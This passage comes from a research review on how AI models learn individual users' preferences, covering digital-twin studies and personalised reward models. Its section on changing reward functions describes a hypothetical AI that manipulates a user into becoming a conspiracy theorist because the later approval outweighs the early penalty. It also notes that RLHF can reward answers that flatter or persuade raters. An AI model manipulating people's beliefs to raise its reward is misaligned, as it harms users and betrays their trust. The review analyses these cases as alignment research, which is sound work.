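| Constructed preference: formed while answering | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: confusion about the task | 4 | A chatbot repeating the user's words, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 |

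The sample is small, and it can't show how often people are inconsistent because Ghafouri and colleagues selected cases with large gaps. The split between categories also depends heavily on how the researchers defined them. They counted a case as a non-attitude if the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, so a greeting would almost inevitably count as one.

A second test of the effect of wording used the PluriHarms dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same but used different words, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of pairs. One person gave 100 to one request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another. Nobody rated an identical request twice, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the wording and how much is ordinary noise.

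The less consistent raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Symmetrical noise would cancel out across many ratings, but a difference like this would not. The scale may partly explain the difference, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives more direct evidence that people can lack a settled preference. Fifty people chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. Four times each, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected and presented it as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and sometimes praised the rejected answer for content specific to it. They could see only one answer at that point, so some may just have forgotten which they had chosen, though that would also suggest the choice had not mattered much to them. The texts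 were unfamiliar and the stakes were low, so the result applies more to preferences between AI answers than to values such as honesty or security. Broader wishes may last much longer. In PRISM-X, a follow-up to PRISM, 92% of participants still endorsed their stated wishes after two years.

Some variation looks like noise only because the model lacks information. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that hunger and arousal make people more impatient, and that people who plan to wait for a larger reward often take a smaller one when it is right in front of them. Marta might choose the cheap flight when she books at lunchtime and the direct one when she books after a night shift. This would look like noise to a model that has only her bookings. A model that also has her work calendar could predict it, so its maximum possible accuracy would be higher.

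Even several sessions of data may not show why a person's choices change. Many participants in the kidney study relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest that participants may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or that making the choices had helped them work out what they thought. If they were tired, a developer should trust their early answers, but if they were working out their views, the later answers are the ones to trust. Because the choices would look the same either way, the researchers conclude that developers also need to ask people for their reasons.

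### Which version of a person should the model match?

Even when someone has clearly changed their mind, it isn't obvious that a model should match their latest preference. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Alice, who for health reasons tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore this and order her fast food. Ordering the food would fail at the task she originally gave the assistant, but refusing would override an adult's choice about what to eat.

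To compare the options, the paper lets a person's reward function R depend on θ, their state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. It then asks which state of mind should judge the outcome of each step t, up to the last step H:

- initial reward: Σ R_θ₀, where the person as they were at the start judges everything
- real-time reward: Σ R_θₜ, where the person at each moment judges that moment
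- final reward: Σ R_θ_H, where the person as they end up judges everything

In another of the paper's examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and showing him one earns the AI −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one earns +100. An AI that maximises real-time reward over three or more steps will convert him, because the later gains outweigh the first loss. Under final reward, it will convert him even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob approves of everything that happened. The paper compares ordinary RLHF to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

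Optimising for initial reward protects Bob if he starts out as a sceptic, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one by leading him back whenever he begins to have doubts. Periodically retraining the model may not help, because Bob would express the same preference that the AI had maintained. Optimising for initial reward also doesn't always prevent influence. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial wish will push him into that life.

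The paper examines five other rules. The AI could use the preferences that the person would have developed without it, or maximise real-time reward without altering how those preferences develop. It could look only one step ahead, or treat one version of the person as correct, such as the one who has reflected most. Or it could act only if every possible version of the person would be at least as well off as if the AI had done nothing. All five have flaws. The last is the most cautious, but it stops the AI from acting when the versions disagree strongly, as Bob's do.

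Refusing all influence would rule out good influence too. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effects lasted at least two months. This is the reverse of Bob's case, and many people would welcome it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* notes that the same numbers can describe harmful or helpful influence depending on the situation they represent, so a reward function alone can't settle which changes are legitimate.

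Philosophers have debated similar questions that don't involve AI. Tomašev and colleagues mention L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences change people in ways they could not have foreseen. An assistant that held Marta to her present values might steer her away from moving in with her father, although she could come to value that life more than her current one. Richard Pettigrew proposes that people whose values change should give weight to the values of their past, present and expected future selves. This means no single self's values decide everything, but someone still has to choose the weights, and more data about Marta's preferences would not determine them.

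Tomašev and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how a person and a user model change together. At each step, the AI moves its user model a fraction λ of the way towards the person's current values. The person adapts to changing circumstances at a rate w, while the AI's influence, α, pulls them back towards the user model. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, the gap between the person and the user model settles at

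gap = v / λ

With λ = 0.1, the user model describes Marta as she was ten steps ago. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts the delay to two steps, but half of each update then comes from her latest behaviour. The mathematical model assumes the AI observes her values exactly, but a real assistant would also copy any noise in that behaviour.

The AI's influence, α, does not appear in the formula for the gap, but it affects how quickly Marta adapts. With the default settings (λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), she would lag 20 steps behind her circumstances if the AI had no influence on her, and 40 steps behind if α were 0.1. In both cases the user model is ten steps behind Marta, so a test of its accuracy would give the same result whether or not the AI was slowing her adaptation. These figures come from equations, not from data on real people, and the equations assume that adapting to her circumstances is good for her.

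## How well can a language model predict a person from surveys and interviews?

Two large studies have compared digital twins with the people they imitate and reached nearly opposite conclusions. A Stanford team led by Joon Sung Park found that a language model given a two-hour interview and a survey came fairly close to matching people's answers as well as they matched their own when retested. A Columbia University team led by Tianyi Peng found that more than 500 survey answers per person added almost nothing to the accuracy achieved with demographic facts alone. It is very likely that both results are right and that most of the difference comes from what each team asked its twins to predict.

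### The interview study

In the summer of 2024, an AI interviewer talked for about two hours with each of the 1,052 American adults Park and colleagues had recruited. The script came from the American Voices Project, an earlier study of life in the United States, and covered childhood, work, health, money, religion and politics. It allowed more than ten minutes for the person's life story and 80 seconds for the last question, which asked what they valued most in life.

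Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The November 2026 revision of the study, now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers tried five kinds of personal data in the prompt, always withholding the person's answer to the question the model was predicting. The table shows how often the model picked the same answer as the person across 150 GSS questions.

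| Prediction from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With demographic facts, the model did barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. With the interview and survey answers together, it closed two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that baseline and how often people gave the same answers when retested. Interviews were better for predicting people's work, background and religion, while survey answers were better for predicting their attitudes.

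Many of the answers were in the transcripts in some form. Park and colleagues had a language model read 200 transcripts and mark whether the person had stated or implied the answer to each GSS question. The model marked about 10% of the answers as stated outright and 41% as either stated or implied. For example, someone who mentioned being on disability for 17 years had implied that they had no supervisor at work.

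In the interviews, people had stated or implied 70% of their answers to questions about facts and behaviour, but only 24% of their answers about social and moral attitudes, the questions closest to values. They had stated just 1% of the attitude answers outright. Where the transcript gave no clear answer, predictions were still five points more accurate with the interview than with demographics alone.

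The average error in predicting personality also fell, to 0.47, when the model had the interview and survey answers. That is about halfway between the demographic baseline's error and the average difference in people's own results when they retook the test.

The interview and survey answers predicted behavior in the games poorly. In the dictator game, a participant decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. Predictions correlated at only 0.13 with the amounts people gave, while the same people's decisions on two occasions correlated at 0.45. Across all five games, the averages were 0.11 and 0.44. People therefore differed in fairly stable ways that two hours of conversation did not reveal. The predictions had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than the 0.27 from using demographics or the 0.28 from predicting the sample average.

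Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves and which values they express, but not how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. If Marta tells her assistant that she is generous, the assistant may learn little about how much she would give.

### Where the 85% comes from

The figure most often quoted from this study is 85%. It appears in Stanford HAI's policy brief on the 2024 version, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, and in a November 2026 paper, *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*. Both correctly describe it as a normalised accuracy, but readers could easily mistake it for the percentage of answers the twins got right.

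The 2024 version used the older model GPT-4o. The revision reports that GPT-4o, given only the interview, had an accuracy of 65.6%, or 83% after normalising. The revision also leaves out 27 GSS questions that closely resemble interview questions. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would give a normalised accuracy of about 75%.

### The Columbia studies

Columbia's twins came from *Twin-2K-500*, whose participants each spent about 145 minutes answering 500 questions over four waves. Of these questions, 279 came from personality tests, 85 tested cognitive abilities, and 48 came from experiments on biases in judgement. The rest included 40 about buying products at given prices, 34 that measured economic preferences such as patience, and 14 about demographics.

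In 2025, Peng and colleagues invited these people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The topics included hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and misinformation. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how likely someone was to apply for a particular job. They also wrote some new material so that the language model, GPT-4.1, could not have seen it in training. *Science Advances* published the results in 2026.

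| Data in the prompt | Accuracy, 1 − (MAD / range) | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| Demographics | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no language model | 62.9% | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the full record and demographics was within chance. The full record did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 still means that the predictions account for only about 4% of the variance in people's answers. (The correlation with no personal data is above zero because some participants saw different versions of the same question.)

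The full record helped a great deal on a few outcomes. For how strongly people felt a lack of control, it raised the correlation from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555, but it raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. Peng and colleagues conclude that twins are somewhat useful for sorting people but much less useful for predicting a particular person's answers.

Correlations were higher for personality, conflict and helping others than for politics. They were also lower for questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, apparently because the twins tended to give that answer. Questions about values often have a more socially acceptable answer.

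### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then described five patterns in the errors. The first, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins differ too little from one another. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those the same language model gave with no personal data (0.175 away on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.252 away).

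Some of this is unavoidable, because the best prediction stays close to the average when a record contains little relevant information about someone. Predictions that correlate at 0.20 with people's answers have the smallest squared error when they vary a fifth as much as the answers do. But the twins also stayed close to the wrong average. On a typical outcome, their average answer was 0.35 standard deviations from the human average.

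The second distortion, stereotyping, affects the differences that remain. Answers based on the full record differed by only 0.132 from those based on demographics alone, so the other 500 or so questions changed the answers fairly little. Marta's twin would answer much as the language model predicts a woman of her age, education and income would.

The third distortion is representation bias. The twins were least accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for people at either end of the scales for political views and religious attendance. Peng and colleagues think the language model's training data may represent these groups poorly.

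Differences in people's consistency may also contribute, since less consistent people are harder to predict. In the interview study, when the model had only demographics, its GSS accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups. When it had the interview and survey answers, the gap was 5.2 points, the same as the gap between groups in retest agreement. The gap by education also fell, from 6.9 to 2.7 points, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

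Ideological bias matters most for modelling values, because the language model's own leanings get into what should be a model of the person's values. Compared with their human counterparts, the Columbia twins gave answers that showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for health care and more acceptance of hiring algorithms. They also rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. Peng and colleagues suggest that these leanings may come from the language model's training text, human feedback or standing instructions.

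The last distortion is hyper-rationality. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to answer correctly even when people did not. They also did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes people favour the option it most resembles. If Marta is prone to this effect, a twin like this will not predict it in her choices.

Park and colleagues tested their own twins for similar distortions and found that richer data reduced most of them. When a twin was given only demographics, its answers matched the person's on 61% of GSS questions and an impersonal simulation's on 75%. With the interview and survey answers, it matched the person on 73% and the impersonal simulation on 64%, the reverse of Columbia's result. The twins' answers still varied only 87% as much as people's, and the extra data did not reduce their hyper-rationality in the games.

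The Stanford twins also responded too strongly to changes in a situation. In five psychology experiments, even twins given the full record typically showed effects 4.9 times as large as those in people. An assistant that used such a twin to test how Marta would respond to a different wording or offer could greatly overestimate how much the change would affect her.

### Why the verdicts differ

The choice of accuracy measure explains very little of the difference between the Stanford and Columbia results. Park and colleagues counted exact matches, while Columbia also gave credit for near misses, which leaves less room for improvement. But when both measures are rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100, the Stanford twins still go from 39 with demographics to 58 with the full record, while Columbia's go from 31.5 to 32.

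The choice of correlation matters more. Peng and colleagues point out that the Stanford team correlated predictions with answers across questions rather than across people. For personality predictions made with the interview, the correlation was 0.83 across each person's five traits but 0.56 across people. In the games, it fell from 0.48 to 0.11.

Even so, 0.56 is nearly three times Columbia's average. The revised Stanford paper also reports correlations across people for the GSS questions. These averaged 0.64 on questions with ordered answers when the model had the interview and survey answers. That figure estimates the correlation between underlying attitudes, which tends to be higher than an ordinary correlation between answers, but probably not by enough to explain the gap with Columbia's average.

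Newer models don't explain the difference either. With GPT-4o, which is older than Columbia's GPT-4.1, the Stanford twins were 12 points more accurate when given the full record than when given only demographics, about the same gain as with Claude Opus 5.5.

In the Stanford study, survey answers alone worked as well as the interview, although interviews had a small advantage of 0.85 points when the researchers compared the predictions with the answers people gave two weeks later. Replacing the interview transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.7%, so the model seems to have relied much more on what people said than on how they said it. Neither team gave its twins the other team's kind of record, so an interview might have improved Columbia's predictions.

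Peng and colleagues also suspect that language models did better on earlier tests because their training data included well-known surveys and experiments. They found some evidence of this in their own studies. People tend to stay with a default option, and the twins showed this effect strongly in a famous experiment but not in a newly written one.

A language model has probably learned a lot about the General Social Survey (GSS), including which answers tend to go together. It's unlikely to have learned the participants' own answers, because Park and colleagues share these only with academic researchers through a data access process. Knowing the survey probably isn't enough to predict a person's answers, since the demographic twins barely did better than guessing the most common answer.

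The best-supported explanation is that the Stanford model's target questions were closer to the data in its prompt. To predict whether someone thought sex before marriage was wrong, it could use their answer to the same question about teenagers aged 14 to 16. Columbia's model often had to predict opinions on topics such as hiring algorithms from personality tests and reasoning problems.

To limit obvious overlaps, Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairs of GSS and interview questions and removed the 27 GSS questions that had a near-duplicate in the interview. Keeping them would have raised the interview's accuracy by 2.9 points, to 72.4%. In an earlier analysis of 59 participants with GPT-4o, they dropped the 80 questions whose answers were most likely to be in a transcript. The interview twins still had a normalised accuracy of 79%, compared with 71% for the demographic ones. The benefit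 therefore comes from more than finding answers in the text, though related questions can still help.

The games in the Stanford study support the same explanation. The people, interviews and language model were the same as for the GSS, but a game about dividing money was unlike anything in the interviews. No transcript stated how the person would play, and the language model that read the transcripts found enough to infer it in only about 5% of cases. On the games, the Stanford twins did no better than Columbia's.

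Both teams also trained boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method, on other participants' answers to the target questions. In the Stanford data, the trees reached 72.6% accuracy using demographics and survey answers, so those answers were informative even without a language model's knowledge of the GSS. In the Columbia data, the trees' correlation stayed below 0.29 even after training on 650 people. The twins did as well as trees trained on about 180 people, without seeing anyone's answers to the new questions. Ahn and colleagues' regression showed that better use of the record could improve Columbia's twins somewhat, but the record seems to contain limited information about many of the outcomes.

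The two teams' conclusions are easier to reconcile if each is limited to the kind of question that team tested. The Columbia team argues that tests should use new questions because researchers and companies want to use twins to answer them. The Stanford team argues that rich data are worth collecting when they cover the subject of the later questions, and accepts that an interview about fashion would be a poor basis for predictions about fitness. When Marta books another flight, her assistant already has data on the subject, as in the Stanford study, but if she asks whether to report a colleague's mistake at the pharmacy, it faces the kind of new question Columbia tested.

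Columbia's data and code are public, which makes its result easier to check. The Stanford team has released its code and gives academic researchers access to the survey answers, but keeps the interview transcripts private. Three of its members co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, although they had already designed the study and collected the data.

### A test on ordinary panel data

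If closeness matters this much, twins should do well when the target questions are drawn at random from the same survey as the personal data. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) ran such a test with the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has followed households since 1984 and was not designed for building twins. It set aside 183 questions at random and predicted 500 participants' answers to them from their answers to up to 728 other questions, plus 38 demographic ones.

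The study tested three models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. One, Qwen 3, was 65–66% accurate with no personal data, 70.6% with demographics and 76.2% with the full record. Its correlation across people rose from 0.265 with demographics to 0.504 with the full record. When it wrote out its reasoning before answering, the correlation reached 0.590, the highest in the study. Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8%.

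These correlations are far above Columbia's 0.20, although the models were small. Kinzinger and Hartmann think the panel's questions reveal more about individuals than the personality and cognitive tests in *Twin-2K-500*. The random split probably also helped, because even after they removed near-duplicate questions, a held-out question about someone's housing could still have several others about housing in the prompt.

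The format of the data also mattered. With the full record, every model predicted more accurately from the original questions and answers than from a written summary, by up to 9.8 points. The summaries lost detail. For example, one participant gave the lowest of six ratings to a statement about getting annoyed when others distract her, but her summary recorded only that she does not get annoyed. Columbia's team found that a summary about a tenth as long as the full record worked nearly as well, but their summaries kept exact scores and showed how each person compared with others. A note that Marta "dislikes long stopovers" has the same weakness as the German summaries, because it doesn't record how much she would pay to avoid one.

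The German result is mainly evidence about predicting people's circumstances. Of the 183 held-out questions, 22% concerned migration and integration, 16% housing, 15% employment and 12% income. Only seven questions were about attitudes, values or personality.

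## How do reward models learn one person's preferences, and how accurate are they?

Surveys and interviews take hours of a person's time, but an assistant can collect choices between answers during ordinary use. Suppose Marta asks how to tell her father that she can't visit at Easter, and the assistant offers two drafts, one warm and long, the other short and plain. Her choice gives a reward model one comparison, and the model learns from such comparisons to predict which of two new answers she would pick.

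### What pooling does to a minority

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that a reward model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons amounts to a majority vote. If many raters have compared the same two answers, the best-fitting scores give each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes. For example, if 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A, the model predicts that every user has a 70% chance of preferring A.

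They also prove that the minority gets the larger error. Say 80% of users would pick A with a probability of 90%, and the other 20% with a probability of 10%. The pooled prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, which is 16 points too low for the majority and 64 points too high for the minority. If the majority grows to 90% of users, the minority's error grows to 72 points.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, calculate how much accuracy a system loses by not knowing the user. Let z be a user's probability of preferring A. Without knowing the user, the system's best strategy is to always give the more popular answer, which matches the user's preference with probability max(E[z], 1 − E[z]), where E is the average over users. If it knows the user, the probability is E[max(z, 1 − z)]. In the example above, knowing the user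 raises the probability from 74% to 90%. It would make no difference if every user were more likely to prefer the same answer.

How much this matters depends on the users. When Dong and colleagues took the majority vote of eight simulated users, it matched one of them, a reward model, on only 33% of pairs and another on 93%. For the five Reddit raters, agreement ranged from 81% to 87%.

An obvious approach is to train a separate reward model for each person. This did well when Dong and colleagues tested eight methods, but their users had supplied thousands of preference comparisons. According to *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025), an assistant often has only 5 to 15 from each user. Personalised designs therefore share most of the model among all users and fit only a small part to each one.

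### A learned vector for each user

In Li and colleagues' method, P-RLHF, the system places Marta's user vector in front of her request, and the language model processes it as if it were a few extra words. Some of its numbers come from any text about her, such as a self-description. The rest come from her choices, and in the simplest version they are

e_u = e₀ + o_u

where e₀ is a generic vector that all users share and o_u is her personal offset. Another version builds every user's vector by mixing a small set of shared ones, which needs fewer numbers per user.

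P-RLHF learns these vectors with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The score is implicit in the language model's own probabilities:

r_u(y) = β log(π(y | x, u) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y when it has request x and user u's vector, and π_ref is the probability that the original model gave to the same answer. An answer gets a high score if training has made it more likely. The constant β controls how far the model may move from the original. For a comparison in which user u chose A over B, the personalised loss, P-DPO, is

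loss = −α log σ(r_u(A) − r_u(B)) − (1 − α) log σ(r_g(A) − r_g(B))

where r_g is the score with the generic vector in place of the user's own. Suppose α is 0.5, and the model gives Marta's choice a probability of 75% with her vector and 40% with the generic one. The penalties are 0.29 and 0.92, so the loss is their average, 0.60. Training then adjusts the shared model and both vectors to reduce it.

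The system uses the generic term, e₀, for anyone who joins after training and so has no vector yet. Its results for them are roughly those of a pooled model, apart from anything it can draw from their self-description. Variational preference learning (VPL), another of the methods Dong and colleagues compared, avoids this problem by training an encoder that immediately turns a few of a new user's comparisons into a vector.

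Such a model can apply a preference very literally. In one experiment, Li and colleagues relabelled the data for ten Reddit raters so that seven always preferred the longer of two summaries and three always preferred the shorter. After training, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three, although the training data contained no empty summaries.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if a person is certain to pick the shorter of two summaries, the correct solution is to rate the shortest possible summary best, because certainty requires an unlimited difference in scores. Li and colleagues count the result as a success because the model found the preference without a description of it. But if a real user, Marta, always picks the shorter of two reasonable drafts, her choices don't show how short is too short.

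On PRISM, P-RLHF's answers won 62–66% of comparisons with those of ordinary DPO. This is weak evidence about real people because GPT-4o picked the winners while role-playing each participant, and the test had only 76 samples from 20 people. A tie also counted as a win for both sides, so two equally good models could each win more than half the time.

### A weighted sum of shared features

Two teams independently proposed a simpler structure. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call theirs PReF, and Barreto and colleagues call theirs a reward-feature model, or RFM. In both, the score of answer y to request x is

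r_u = w_u · φ(x, y)

The function φ is a neural network, shared by all users, that represents each answer as a short list of features. Only the weights w_u are specific to each user. Suppose there are two features, warmth and brevity, and Marta's weights are −0.5 and 1.5, respectively.

| | Warmth | Brevity | Marta's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 × 0.8 + 1.5 × 0.2 = −0.10 |
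| Draft B | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.7 = 0.95 |

The difference is 1.05, and σ(1.05) is 0.74, so the model predicts that she will pick B with a probability of 74%.

Her actual choice then changes the weights. One step of gradient descent, the standard way to reduce the penalty, is

new w = old w + η(1 − p)(φ(chosen) − φ(rejected))

where p is the probability that the model gave to the draft she chose and η sets the size of the step. With η = 1, the results are:

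| Marta picks | p | New weights (warmth, brevity) | New probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.74 | (−0.66, 1.63) | 77% |
| A | 0.26 | (−0.06, 1.13) | 65% |

The surprising choice moves the weights almost three times as far. It moves both weights because A is warmer as well as longer, and one choice isn't enough to tell which feature she liked. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution. Comparisons that vary one feature at a time would help solve it.

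After each new comparison, PReF refits the user's weights to all of their comparisons so far. It penalises large weights so that a few odd choices don't distort them. While φ stays fixed, this is logistic regression, so the fitting can't get stuck on a solution that isn't the best one. An RFM fits a new user in much the same way.

Learning φ is harder because the features and everyone's weights are both unknown. Training can produce quite different results depending on its random starting values. Shenfeld and colleagues reduce this instability by first arranging the choices in a table of users and comparisons, then extracting the few patterns that explain most of the choices. This requires many people to judge the same pairs, which rarely happens in real data. PRISM has almost no such overlap, so the team used language models to add simulated judgements.

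The features also have no fixed meaning. Suppose the network had learned "warmth plus brevity" and "brevity minus warmth" instead. With weights of 0.5 and 1, draft A would score 0.5 × 1.0 + 1 × (−0.6) = −0.10 and draft B would score 0.5 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.95, as before. Every prediction about Marta would be the same, but nobody could read from her weights how much she cares about warmth. Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4 to name their features from answers that scored very high or low. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal", and some resembled the traits they had given their simulated users.

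Score levels have no fixed meaning either, so Marta's 0.95 for a letter to her father may not mean the same as a 0.95 for a recipe. *PerSPL* (2026) centres the scores within each pair to make them more comparable across requests. It can then estimate which other answers a user would like, and train on these guesses along with the user's few real comparisons.

Barreto and colleagues found that a reward-feature model (RFM) has to learn its shared features, φ, from data that record who made each choice. Refitting only the last layer of a pooled model to each new user did no better than using the pooled model unchanged. With ten examples per user, an RFM correctly predicted about 70% of the choices of 500 users who were not in its training data. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same examples in the prompt, did no better than chance.

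However, the users in this test were simulated. Each one liked or disliked 13 measurable features, such as an answer's length or number of adverbs, so their preferences were weighted sums of those features by construction, which suited the RFM. A language model's knowledge of people is little help in guessing that a user likes adverbs. In a small test of PReF with real people, 28 volunteers each made 15 choices and then preferred its personalised answers to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57–77%). This shows that the method can be useful, but it doesn't measure how often the reward model predicts a person's choice.

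Another weakness is that each weight stays the same in every situation. Marta may want one-line answers at the pharmacy counter but long ones when she asks about her father's heart medication. Because φ also takes the request as input, a feature could reflect the length most people want in each case, but it could not reflect that Marta's preferred length varies more than theirs.

### Models that write a rubric before judging

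A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before scoring answers, so it can apply different standards to different requests. Ryan and colleagues' system, SynthesizeMe, does this using only prompts. A language model generates a possible reason for each of a user's choices, and the system keeps the reasoning that best predicts the user's other choices. It then writes a persona and adds the most informative past choices as examples.

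*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that receives a request, two answers and three of the user's past choices. The model writes a persona that fits the situation, derives a rubric with a weight for each criterion, and scores both answers. When one PRISM participant asked for music recommendations, the rubric gave 30 points to helpfulness and 10 to creativity. When the same person asked about moral responsibility, the rubric left out creativity and gave 15 points to philosophical engagement.

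Training has three stages. The model first imitates assessments by OpenAI's o3, after a filter has removed unsuitable ones. It then practises by reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = 0.5 × PR + 1 × OR

The process reward (PR) is another language model's score, from 0 to 1, for how well the assessment covers the user's criteria. If the user hasn't stated any, a language model infers them from the user's past choices. The outcome reward (OR) is 1 if the answer the user chose gets the higher score and 0 if it doesn't. A wrong prediction with a process reward of 1 earns 0.5 in total, and a correct prediction with a process reward of 0 earns 1. In the last stage, the share of difficult pairs gradually rises and only the outcome reward counts.

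Imitation alone raised accuracy from 56.4% to 66.8% on choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 71.1%, and training on the difficult pairs raised it to 72.7%. On PRISM, most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which raised accuracy from 57.1% to 63.8%.

The model can also write several assessments of the same pair and average the scores, since any one persona may be a poor guess. Zhang and colleagues sort users into 50 groups to find similar ones, then add scores based on those users' choices. Eight assessments from the user's own history and four from similar users gave 74.3% accuracy on Chatbot Arena and 67.5% on PRISM. The best combination, 16 from the user's history and eight from similar users, gave 75.9% and 68.1%. Assessments from similar users help only in small numbers,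 since with 16 of each kind, accuracy fell slightly below that of a single assessment.

Writing an assessment takes longer than computing a score, and the method needs three past choices before it works well. A readable persona can also look more trustworthy than it is, because the accuracy figure covers only the final choice. The method can predict that choice correctly but explain it wrongly, as with Marta's direct flight. The process reward discourages such errors where people have stated their criteria, but much less where another language model has guessed them.

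Seo and Lee (2026) report in *P-Check* that a similar approach improves accuracy. Their system writes a checklist for each judgement and gives more weight to items that help separate the answers a user prefers from those the user rejects.

### Accuracy on real choices

The Chatbot Arena and PRISM figures come from PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan and colleagues built from the choices of 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. The answer each person preferred counts as correct. The benchmark includes only users with at least five comparisons, and only requests that a language model rated as suitable for personalisation. Ryan and colleagues removed PRISM pairs with nearly equal ratings, and finally kept the pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed most, which removed many pairs where one answer was plainly better.

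The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results on this benchmark. All the methods use the same language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Language model as judge, no personal data | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Judge with a SynthesizeMe prompt | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| VPL (a vector for each user) | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
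| Reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM, one assessment | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, eight own and four similar users | 74.3% | 67.5% |

The pooled model uses no information about the individual, yet its advantage over random guessing is roughly three quarters of P-GenRM's (17 points versus 24 on Chatbot Arena, and 13 versus 18 on PRISM). It also beats VPL on both datasets, perhaps partly because Zhang and colleagues trained it on the data from before the filtering. A personalised model's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the pooled model's, just as predictions of survey answers need to be compared with the item mean. In larger versions with 70 billion parameters, the pooled model reached 71.1% on Chatbot Arena and P-GenRM 73.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

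*PEBS* (2026) reports a similar figure for a pooled model, which predicted 64.0% of the choices of PRISM participants outside its training data. The two results used differently selected pairs, so they aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that about 64% is typical for pooled models of this size on PRISM.

P-GenRM's lead over the pooled model could come partly from reasoning before it judges, which isn't specific to the individual. Giving the same model another user's data is a cleaner test of personalisation. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to define the gain from personalisation as the accuracy with a user's own reward model minus the accuracy with another user's.

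Zhang and colleagues ran something close to this test. When P-GenRM used only the histories of eight users chosen for their similarity to the person, its accuracy was 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, 6 and 8 points lower than when it made one assessment from the person's own history. A person's own choices therefore contain information missing from similar people's choices.

The benchmark didn't retest people on the same choices, so its noise ceiling is unknown. In the small retest described earlier, people's choices between AI answers implied a ceiling of about 80%. If the ceiling is similar here, P-GenRM's 74% on Chatbot Arena leaves little room for improvement, but that retest used different kinds of answers. A model that accurately predicts which of two answers a person prefers may also still be poor at picking the best from a larger set. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*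 (2026), SynthesizeMe's judge did little better than chance at picking the best of 64 answers.

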